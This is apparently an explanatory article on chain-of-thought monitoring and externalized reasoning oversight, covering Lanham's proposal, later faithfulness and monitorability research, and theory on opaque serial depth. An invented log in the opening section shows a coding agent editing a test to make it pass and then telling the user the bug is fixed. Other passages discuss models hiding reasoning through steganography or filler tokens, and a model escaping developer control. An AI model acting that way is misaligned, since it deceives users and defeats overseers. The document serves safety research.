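# Externalized reasoning oversight: reviewing the chain-of-thought logs of AI models

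## The proposal and the conditions it sets

Externalized reasoning oversight is a proposal in AI safety for supervising language models by reading the reasoning they write in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another AI system can search this text for signs of deception, power-seeking or other reasoning that the developer would not accept. Tamera Lanham named and described the idea in August 2022. Researchers from several AI companies revived it in 2025 as chain-of-thought monitoring.

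A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes before giving an answer or taking an action. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes chains of thought as streams of synthetic text that come before the answer to a complex query. In 2022 users got a chain of thought by adding a line such as "let's think step by step" to a question. The model then wrote out intermediate steps and got more answers right, especially in mathematics. The best result Lanham could cite at the time was 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

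Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the code runs, and not on the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give this as the reason such reasoning is worth reading. When an ordinary model reasons on request, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. RL on results shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to the final answer, so the reasoning may contain things that training punishes in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

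Developers can store a model's chain of thought together with its actions and outputs, in a record called a log. An AI monitor is a model that reads another model's logs and flags those that look wrong. Human reviewers also read logs, usually the flagged ones.

### An invented log

The log below is made up. A user has asked a coding agent (a model that can open and edit files and run programs) to fix a billing program that fails one of its tests.

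| Step | What the agent does | What the agent writes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests. One fails: it expects a total of 90 and the program returns 100. | "The discount isn't being applied. Find where the total is computed." |
| 2 | Opens the billing code. | "The discount gets lost between three functions. A real fix means rewriting how they pass the order along." |
| 3 | Opens the test file and changes the expected total from 90 to 100. | "The task counts as done when the tests pass. Changing the number in the test is much quicker." |
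| 4 | Runs the tests again. All pass. | "Good. Report it as fixed, no need to mention the test." |
| 5 | Tells the user that the billing bug is fixed. | |

Someone who reads only the middle column sees an edit to a test file, a clean run and a claim of success. The edit looks a little odd, but programmers also change tests for good reasons, such as when the shop has dropped the discount. To tell whether this edit was justified, the reader would have to open the billing code and find out which total is right. Someone who also reads the right-hand column learns at step 3 that the agent knew the program was broken and went for the passing test instead. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Korbak and colleagues mention "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" among the phrases that researchers have found in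 the reasoning of real misbehaving models.

Suppose the agent instead writes at step 3, "The discount ended last month, so this test is out of date," and then makes exactly the same edit. If that belief led to the edit, the edit was an honest mistake, or not a mistake at all. If the agent wanted a quick pass all along and the sentence played no part in the edit, a reader who sees the right-hand column will judge the agent less accurately than one who sees only the middle column. Lanham's conditions are mostly meant to rule out this second case.

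### Lanham's three conditions

Lanham wrote *Externalized reasoning oversight* as part of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. She was concerned that a model could reason its way to convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation or acquiring power, which are useful for almost any further aim. Such a model could produce acceptable outputs for a long time. She argued that supervising the reasoning should give stronger guarantees than supervising outputs, because the overseer would see the process that caused the output. This holds only if the written reasoning is that process, so she made the proposal conditional.

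Developers first need tests of whether a model's reasoning is authentic. Lanham defined authenticity as whatever is needed to trust that disapproved reasoning could not go undetected, and conceded that this was vague. A commenter from Ought, a research organisation with a similar programme, proposed a tighter definition, that reasoning is authentic if it is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. In the invented log, the reviewer can follow the sentences (legible), nothing that moved the agent to edit the test is missing from them (complete), and the thought about speed caused the edit rather than just preceding it (causally responsible). Researchers can alter a sentence halfway through a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham had drafted several tests, but she said they gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof even when combined.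 She did not post them publicly, so that web scrapers would not add them to the training data of later models.

The proposal also requires models that pass such tests, and Lanham sketched two ways to build them. The first is to give the model fewer layers. Layers process each token one after another, so a model with fewer layers can do less step-by-step work internally and has to rely more on what it has written. The second is to add an adversary during training, a separate network whose task is to predict the final answer from the model's internal state while the model is still reasoning. Training penalises the model whenever the adversary succeeds, which should keep the answer from forming internally before the written reasoning has led to it. Lanham did not present either method as a complete solution. She also noted that a model with authentic reasoning would not be a safe alternative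 to its rivals if it performed much worse, since few people would use it.

Once the developer has the tests and authentic models, it can oversee the reasoning in two ways that Lanham described. First, during deployment, automated tools, possibly much simpler than the model they check, can scan the reasoning before any action takes effect. If they find something unacceptable, they block the action and raise an alarm. In the invented case, a monitor would stop the agent at step 3. Second, during training, human raters can approve or disapprove of the reasoning itself, and the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on their verdicts so that it learns to reason in approved ways.

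She warned that the fine-tuning starts to resemble optimising against one's own detector, and that a model under that pressure may learn to obscure its reasoning, perhaps through steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text). Suppose raters mark the agent down for its remark about the quicker route. A later version might stop tampering with tests, or it might keep tampering and leave out the remark. Raters see only the text, so they would score both versions equally well. Training on the reasoning may therefore make it less reliable for filtering. Researchers have since begun to study experimentally how much damage such training does.

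### The debate under the post

The objection that drew the longest exchange concerns unintended harm. The commenter argued that humans who drive a species to extinction seldom intend to. They drain a marsh or spray a pesticide for some other purpose, and the species dies because nobody was trying to keep it alive. An AI system with a large project could harm people in the same way without thinking about them, so an overseer who searches its reasoning for bad intentions would find none. To raise an alarm, the overseer would have to work out the plan's consequences independently, and the plan might be very complicated. On a smaller scale, the coding agent might delete a file that looks unused but that another team's payroll depends on. The log would not mention payroll because the agent never considered it.

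Lanham replied by narrowing the claim. She wanted to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, and this failure involves none. Even if the proposal succeeded completely, she said, other dangers would remain. Another commenter suggested that several differently trained or prompted models, all reasoning in text, might look for side effects in one another's plans. The objector had anticipated a similar idea, arguing that one can order an AI to consider whether its plan kills people, but that there are countless other things worth protecting. In the objector's view, asking the AI which questions to ask amounts to asking it what humans should do, which is safe only if it is already aligned. A third commenter thought that training on many examples of due concern for human welfare might generalise, and the objector put the chance of that at about 10%. The objector seems to be right on the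 narrow point, and Lanham more or less granted it. A log can reveal a model's motive or plan but not a consequence the model did not think of, though a monitor with knowledge of its own might still spot one from the actions described.

A second criticism was that a model that must explain its decisions will lose to one that need not, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. The commenter who raised this "legibility penalty" exempted mathematics and programming, where people can check the result however it was produced. The same commenter predicted that training on correct conclusions would pull the text away from human language, because a model gains by packing more into each token than a person would, and that penalizing this drift would preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. Others agreed that the field had long been moving towards systems with no readable intermediate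 steps. One of them thought an AI that reasons legibly might still be good enough for all written, checkable work, even if it would be bad at controlling a fusion reactor. The internet and remote work have already made such work a large part of the economy.

Lanham's view has so far held up better on this point than her critics expected. Writing out the reasoning became a main way to improve performance, which led to reasoning models. She had counted on something like this. In a later interview she called the proposal a bet on the default world continuing, though by then she had become more worried that some new technique would give models time to think without leaving readable text. The prediction about drift has not yet been confirmed or refuted, and in 2025 drift was a leading concern of the people who revived her idea.

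The third objection concerned the first condition. If researchers could verify that visible reasoning is complete and faithful to what goes on inside a model, they would have solved interpretability (working out what a neural network is computing), or at least a problem as hard as eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). On this view, Lanham had moved the difficulty without reducing it. In a related comment, a reader pointed out that people rationalise even in their private thoughts, and asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham answered that good tests should detect reasoning that plays no causal role, and that some methods split the reasoning across separate contexts, which leaves less room for a long motivated argument.

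Her answer meets only part of the objection. An experimenter can test whether a given sentence influenced the answer by changing the sentence. Showing that *nothing else* influenced it means searching for something that is, by assumption, not in the written reasoning, so that part of the objection still holds. Lanham's later position was more modest. In a comment collected in *All of tamera's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, where her user name is tamera, she proposed measuring faithfulness task by task and withholding trust wherever it is low. Commenting alongside her, Sam Bowman wrote that the first faithfulness experiments of 2023 made "a pretty discouraging picture of standard CoT as a mechanism for oversight", and he suggested looking for other training methods with better guarantees.

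Lanham left open whether developers should train a model end to end, from question to final answer, with the reasoning as one long text in between. Ought wanted to avoid such training. Its approach, factored cognition, breaks a question into sub-questions and gives each to a separate model call without the wider context. To answer "Did this paper use a placebo? If so, what was it?", a program makes a series of smaller calls and records the input and output of each, so that an engineer can inspect the step that went wrong. Separating the steps partly replaces tests. A step that receives only two sentences cannot act on a motive formed elsewhere unless one of those sentences conveys it, so the recorded text comes much closer to being complete. What happens within a step stays as opaque as before, and the legibility penalty is probably larger for a model that may never be given the whole problem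 at once.

### Visibility, faithfulness, monitorability

Lanham's "authenticity" combined several properties that later writers have separated. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visibility, faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is visible if an observer has access to it, whether or not it is accurate. A step of reasoning is faithful if it reflects the internal computation behind the output, which requires both that the model's activations (its internal numerical states) encode the step's content and that this encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable by a given kind of monitor if that monitor detects it on fresh cases more accurately than a simple baseline. In the invented log, the agent's remark about the quicker route is visible if the developer keeps the log, and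 faithful if the wish for speed did lead to the edit. Test-tampering is monitorable if some monitor, reading many such logs, can tell it from legitimate test updates better than a fixed guess would.

These properties do not always occur together. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge security analyses written by an openly available model, DeepSeek-14B. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while a rule that always said "correct" would have matched 53%. Separate interventions on the model's activations had given some causal evidence that the stated reasoning affected its answers, so the jury's failure reflects the jurors' poor judgment of security and is not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. In a companion study, a monitor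 correctly identified the answers that a misleading hint had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the monitor's success does not prove that the chain of thought contributed anything. Both samples are small, so the results are more useful as counterexamples than as estimates.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls monitorability a two-sided property because a better monitor raises it, and so does an agent whose thoughts are easier to understand. To illustrate the usual scores, suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 logs, 10 of them bad, and flags 8 of the bad ones and 20 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of bad logs that it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless logs that it wrongly flags, is 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged logs that are bad, is 8 out of 28, or about 29%, so most of the flags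 a human reviewer checks will be false alarms. Accuracy would be misleading here, because this monitor classifies 97.8% of the logs correctly, while one that flags nothing would get 99%.

Whether oversight needs faithful chains of thought or only monitorable ones depends on what the reviewer infers from them. *CoT Is Not Explainability (2025)* argues that current chains of thought can mislead and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a chain of thought as an explanation, for example of why a model recommended a treatment. A monitor has an easier job because it only has to predict whether the behaviour is bad, and an incomplete chain of thought can be enough for that. If an agent writes that it will rig a test, the reviewer can act on the remark without knowing the rest of the model's reasoning. But a reviewer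 who concludes that a model is safe because its chain of thought shows nothing suspicious has to assume that any harmful reasoning would have appeared there, which again requires the chain of thought to be complete.

Oversight also depends on which text the reviewer reads. The raw trace is the chain of thought as the model generated it. A provider may instead release a processed trace, such as a shortened or filtered summary. Li and colleagues rank the possible evidence by its distance from the computation: internal activations, the raw trace, the processed trace, and the explanation that the user sees. Each step away from the computation can lose information. A summary may drop the hedging, false starts and self-corrections, and may add coherence that the original lacked. A fair-sounding summary of the invented log would be "The agent investigated the failing test and updated it to match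 the program's output." This is accurate but omits the motive. The ranking is an argument about what may happen, and the paper's experiments did not measure how much summaries lose.

When a provider withholds the raw trace, researchers can still ask the model to reason in its visible answer and study that text. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares raw traces with visible reasoning in six reasoning models and reports systematic differences in features such as self-talk, verification and backtracking. For some models, one or two of these features distinguished the two with more than 90% accuracy. Visible reasoning may therefore not be a reliable substitute for the withheld trace.

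### The 2025 revival

In July 2025, Korbak and 40 co-authors revived the idea with much more prominent backing. They included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and wrote as individuals, not for their employers. Bowman, who had been so discouraged two years earlier, was one of four outside endorsers. By then, reasoning models had arrived and their logs had proved useful. Researchers had used them to catch models exploiting flaws in their scoring, to spot early signs of unwanted goals in models that had not yet acted on them, and to find tests that went wrong because of a bug or because the model had identified the situation as a test.

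However, the paper calls chain-of-thought monitoring "imperfect", because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and its title calls the opportunity "fragile", because readable reasoning may be a by-product of current training methods. More RL on results could make the text less legible as English, as the 2022 commenter predicted. Grading the chain of thought directly, even for brevity or politeness, could make it less faithful. Training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Similarly, a company that repeatedly uses a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks may select for models whose reasoning does not set the monitor off. New architectures that reason in internal numerical states could eliminate the text entirely.

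Because of this worry, the authors recommended that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release), and consider the scores in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or document why it released a model whose architecture makes its reasoning unreadable. The authors thought a developer could reasonably accept some loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better aligned and reduced monitorability only slightly.

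They took no position on whether companies should show the raw trace to users. If more people read it, they would report more problems. But a company whose customers read the raw trace has legal and reputational reasons to make it look presentable, and Lanham had warned about training it to look that way.

They also cautioned that when a model can do a task without writing down its reasoning, monitoring may catch some misbehaviour, but an innocent chain of thought is weak evidence of safety. It is stronger evidence when the task is so hard that the model has to reason in text. They thought it likely that many of the most serious harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, involve tasks this hard, but left open whether the most serious harms in general do.

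## Theoretical arguments that reasoning must appear in the text

The claim that some tasks are too hard without written reasoning is based on the design of the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all leading language models. Lanham's suggestion to give a model fewer layers, so that it relies more on its text, is based on the same idea.

### How many steps fit into one token

A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in its context and passes it up through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention combines the vector at one position with the vectors that the layer below produced at earlier positions. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down, so layer 3 cannot use anything layer 10 has computed, whether at the current token or an earlier one. In a 60-layer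 model, a result can depend on at most 60 consecutive layers of computation before the next token appears. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but does not raise this limit.

A transformer can perform more computation steps in sequence by writing tokens. In a 60-layer model, the top layer's output determines the next token, which the model adds to the text and feeds back in at the bottom layer, so all 60 layers can build on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Over 1,000 tokens, the model can perform up to 60,000 layers of sequential computation, but any sequence longer than 60 layers has to pass through a token that an observer can record.

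Suppose five cards lie in a row, A B C D E, and someone asks which card is on the far right after a series of swaps.

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | C A B D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C A E D B |
| Positions 1 and 2 | A C E D B |

A model that writes out the arrangement after each swap can work out the next one from the previous arrangement and a single swap, so the hundredth swap is no harder than the first. A model that answers immediately has to work through all the swaps inside its layers. One layer can add many numbers at once because their order doesn't affect the sum, but the order of the swaps affects the result, so the model can't use the same shortcut.

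Even so, the model could handle more than one swap per layer. One layer could merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, the next could merge those, and so on, halving the list each time. If each round took one layer, 20 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. The formal results show only that any fixed number of layers fails once the list is long enough, and the list may have to be very long.

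Trained models fail much earlier. Li, Liu and their co-authors trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. The models could solve the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five. Models trained to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back did worse than those with a chain, so the benefit did not come just from the extra training information.

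### What the theorems establish

Theorists model a transformer as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose size grows only polynomially (like n² or n³ for an input of length n), and whose gates can output the majority value of their inputs. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can solve, depending on the chain's length.

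| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with about log n of memory, so little or no gain |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input, including the card task |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

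These results assume that the card task lies outside TC⁰, which complexity theorists widely believe but nobody has proved. The proofs of what a chain makes possible also use an idealised form of attention and slightly change how the vectors are rescaled. Li, Liu and their co-authors got a tighter limit by assuming that the model stores each number with a fixed precision, as real models do. Without a chain, such a model cannot tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain inside TC⁰.

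A theorem about what some transformer could do with a chain leaves open how much a particular trained model needs its own. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, address this. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit (one of fixed depth) can reach on it:

ceiling = max over shallow circuits C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

Here x is a random input and y(x) is the correct answer for x. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the developer trained it. On one task that involves combining rearrangements of five items, the ceiling for long inputs is the accuracy of random guessing.

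Another of their theorems bears more directly on whether a chain could be a story that the model makes up after finding the answer. Suppose a shallow procedure tries to imitate the model's chains, and let η be the average distance between the imitations and the real ones, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Then

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

If a model scores 95% on a task where shallow computation can score at most 20%, any shallow imitation of its chains must be at least 0.75 away from the real ones. The model therefore cannot have produced the whole chain by shallow computation, and at least some tokens must build on earlier ones, though individual sentences could still be padding.

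He and colleagues also tested openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These losses show that the models use their chains, but not that the problems require one. The ceilings of these benchmarks are unknown, and a model that has learned to rely on a chain may do worse without one than a similar model trained to answer directly.

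### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reading chains of thought might work. The first, necessity, is that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory to store intermediate results. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

If necessity holds for a task, any model that completes it must have written down some of the information it used, so an overseer who could read that information would be guaranteed some evidence of how the model did the task. For example, a model could not plan a long cyberattack without writing some of the plan in its log. Propensity gives no such guarantee, so a chain of thought that shows no misbehavior is weak evidence on tasks that do not require one. Propensity might also weaken if training penalizes long chains or if the model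 learns that someone is reading them. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of the monitoring success they cited came from necessity and how much from propensity. Later experiments have graded tasks by how much they require a chain of thought.

The guarantee also covers only reasoning that needs many dependent steps. In the invented billing log, tracing the lost discount through three functions may take a long series of such steps, but deciding that it would be quicker to edit the test takes very few. The model could have to write out some of the tracing while its motive stayed inside the network. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. The argument is strongest when the harmful part itself requires long planning.

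### When the words do not describe the work

The theorems limit computation but don't determine what the tokens mean. A model could track five cards by assigning a plant name to each of their 120 possible arrangements and writing the matching name after each swap. Korbak and colleagues expect readable text because of what they call a natural language prior. Models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words as people do. This is a claim about the effects of training, and no theorem supports it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) think that this initial training has so far shaped chains of thought more than reinforcement learning has, but that this may change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning (*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*).

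Filler tokens are the extreme case of text that does not describe the model's computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, when each digit is summed separately and any tens are dropped. The model failed on the harder versions without intermediate tokens, but reached 100% accuracy when it could process a row of dots before answering. With dots, it reached 94% on a related task involving pairs of disguised numbers.

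Dots can help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. At one layer, the model can use each dot to add a different pair of numbers, and at the next it can check whether any third number completes a pair. The dots are processed in parallel, so they add width but no depth. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with polynomially many dots still cannot solve anything outside TC⁰. Dots would therefore not enable a model to track a long enough series of card swaps.

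In 2024 this was mostly a concern about future models. The small model learned to use filler only after training on worked solutions that split into parallel parts; ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common benchmarks.

Some large models now benefit from filler text without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and told it to answer directly. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2, another openly available model, went from 18% to 36%. The effect was much smaller on some other tasks, and a third model, Qwen 3, gained a little on one task and nothing on another.

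Brauer and colleagues also checked whether the models did relevant work at the dots. When they copied the internal states at those positions from one question into the processing of another, the first question's answer became much more likely. In one test with 100 dots, the model switched completely to that answer in 13% of cases. The internal work looked more like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation, which fits the theory. A monitor could miss a good deal of parallel work even if every long sequence of steps still had to go through the text.

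### Reasoning in internal vectors

The argument assumes that the model can only pass information back to its lower layers as a token, but developers can change this. In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the model feeds the vector from its top layer straight back into the bottom one instead of converting it to a token. It can then carry out a long series of steps without producing any text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

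Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much sequential computation a model's design allows without producing anything people can interpret. It is the length of the longest path through the computation that does not pass through an interpretable point, such as a token. To calculate it, they break the network into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers then takes two steps, because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9, with 2 from the first hidden layer, 4 from the second and 3 from the output.

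The upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Text length makes little difference in a standard transformer, and doubling it adds only 8 to the smallest model's bound. Other designs behave very differently. Below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the vectors, and K the number of steps in the chain of thought.

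| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning, with a vector in place of each token | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that the model can keep rewriting across queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The results depend heavily on which points count as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that drafts a block of text and revises it over several passes. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if people can't.

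Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to fix this choice in advance. They count a token as a readable point if the model began by learning to imitate human-understandable material, its set of possible outputs has not grown beyond that material, and the developer has not turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer that can read up to S tokens at once, the depth is then roughly

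L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of width 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens gets 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the stack of layers twice before each token would double that. Feeding vectors back for 1,000 steps would raise it to about 5 million.

Sheffield and colleagues found that no openly available model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown little in recent years. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Outsiders cannot check this because companies keep these designs secret. The researchers therefore suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's. They quote a partial disclosure by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is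 within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A company can calculate this measure before it trains a model, when changing the design is still fairly easy. But the measure ignores most of what training does to the text, so a chain that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. Low depth is therefore evidence that long reasoning has to pass through the tokens, but the developer still has to test whether anyone can understand them.

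### Reading the internals or writing more down

Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford University, argues that developers will never be able to put all of a model's computation into words. A model processes the whole question before it writes its first token, and each later token comes from another pass through the model, which may involve far more computation than can be read from the token. If the model settled on its answer while reading the question, the chain of thought it writes is at best a story about how it might have reached that answer. Potts concludes that overseers should learn to monitor internal states, though he doubts that current interpretability tools are good enough. He still considers chain-of-thought monitoring useful for now.

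He is right that the text will never be complete. Even the smallest Gemma 3 model may have room for thousands of sequential operations between one token and the next. But the necessity argument requires only that long reasoning leave readable traces, so his objection is stronger against the ideal of full verbalization than against monitoring. It matters most for short, decisive thoughts like the billing agent's preference for the quick route. Brauer and colleagues offer some support for his alternative. They used an AI judge to interpret the signals and recovered the hidden intermediate values from the models' internal states in 82–94% of cases, even though the visible text was only filler. However, these values were things like numbers and city names, in tasks that had clearly separate steps, and a motive would probably be much harder to recognise.

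Karthik, Liza and colleagues, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, propose instead to limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. They expect that training a small model to reason at great length would be expensive, partly because a model can do some things, such as recalling a fact, more efficiently inside its layers than in text. Their design lets a larger model stop at an intermediate layer whenever a token is easy to predict. Training first teaches the model to stop where an intermediate layer already gives nearly the same prediction as the top one. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for using fewer layers while still getting the answer right. This should discourage the model from using spare layers to prepare later steps without showing them in the text. The design would also save computation, which gives developers a commercial reason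 to adopt it.

Karthik and colleagues have so far reported results only for the first stage, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At their preferred setting, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens but skipped only 6.4% of its layers on average. An AI judge rated the coherence of its answers at 7.5 out of 10, against 8.9 for the original model. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4% of the layers, but coherence fell to 1.1. They have not yet shown that any reasoning moved into the text, and they warn that the model might learn to write filler to get more computation. Their method also leaves the maximum opaque depth unchanged, because the model can still use every layer on any token. A firmer guarantee would require capping the number of layers, which would remove the full passes they wanted to keep for difficult tokens.

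## Experiments on whether the text reflects the reasoning

Transformer theory describes limits on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but not how much a given model relies on what it writes. Researchers have tested this reliance by editing a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes, or by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer and checking whether it appears in the chain of thought.

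### Editing the text

By 2023 Lanham was working at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran four editing tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They collected 100 chains of thought for every question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences and were much shorter than those of later reasoning models.

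Two of the tests are for detecting post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled. In the truncation test, the experimenter cuts the chain after each sentence and asks for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a four-sentence chain as after all four, the last three made no difference to the answer.

Suppose a model matches its final answer 50% of the time with none of the four sentences in its chain of thought, then 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the time as the experimenter restores them one by one. The score is the area between this curve and a flat line at 100%. The gaps between the two are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so with straight lines between the points, the four strips have average heights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Each strip is a quarter of the chain wide, which makes the area about 0.24. A score of 0 would mean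 that the text never changed the answer.

In the mistake test, another language model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the tested model continues from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. After an edit changed the 24% to 20%, it arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead. The mistake score is the same kind of area.

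| Question set | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
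| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time in the three science sets. The scores had little to do with how much the chain helped. The chain raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest scores. A low score also doesn't prove that the text is false. A model may not need written steps to determine that light and sound are both waves, but may still correctly write down how it reached that answer.

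The other two tests check whether the text could help the model in ways a reader can't see. A model might use its choice of words as a code that people can't read. To check this, Lanham and her co-authors had another model reword the opening of each chain without seeing the question, and the tested model then finished the chain. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every set. They also replaced whole chains with filler dots, in case the model was using the extra tokens for computation that it didn't write down. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any set and slightly lowered it on two. Brauer and colleagues later got large gains from filler with DeepSeek V3, so this result doesn't hold for every model.

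Larger models depended less on their chains of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Even smaller models gained little from reasoning. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, dependence fell as the models grew and as the problems got easier, probably because a model that can already answer a question has less use for its chain. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to pick a less capable model, but the addition results suggest that giving a capable model harder problems would also work.

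Recent reasoning models seem to depend on their chains of thought when solving hard problems. The models that He, Fan and colleagues tested lost more than 50 percentage points of accuracy without them, whereas on AQuA in 2023 the chain of thought added only 15 points.

Researchers can also measure dependence more finely than by counting changed answers. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to be more faithful, scores each step by how much the model's confidence in its answer drops when the experimenter removes that step and everything after it:

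score of step i = log p(answer | question, whole chain) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

If cutting the chain before step 3 lowers the probability of the answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still gives the same answer, so the original test records no change. The finer score is log(0.99/0.60), or about 0.5.

Lanham and her co-authors acknowledged that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. All of these tests could therefore rule out only particular kinds of failure, and they didn't know whether their list was complete. Suppose a user hints that the answer is B, and the model writes a chemistry argument for B. If the experimenter breaks the argument, the answer may well change. The chain would then pass the test because the answer depends on it, but someone reading it wouldn't learn that the hint prompted the argument.

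### Planting a cause in the prompt

To catch an unmentioned hint, the experimenter has to know that it was there. The simplest way is to plant it.

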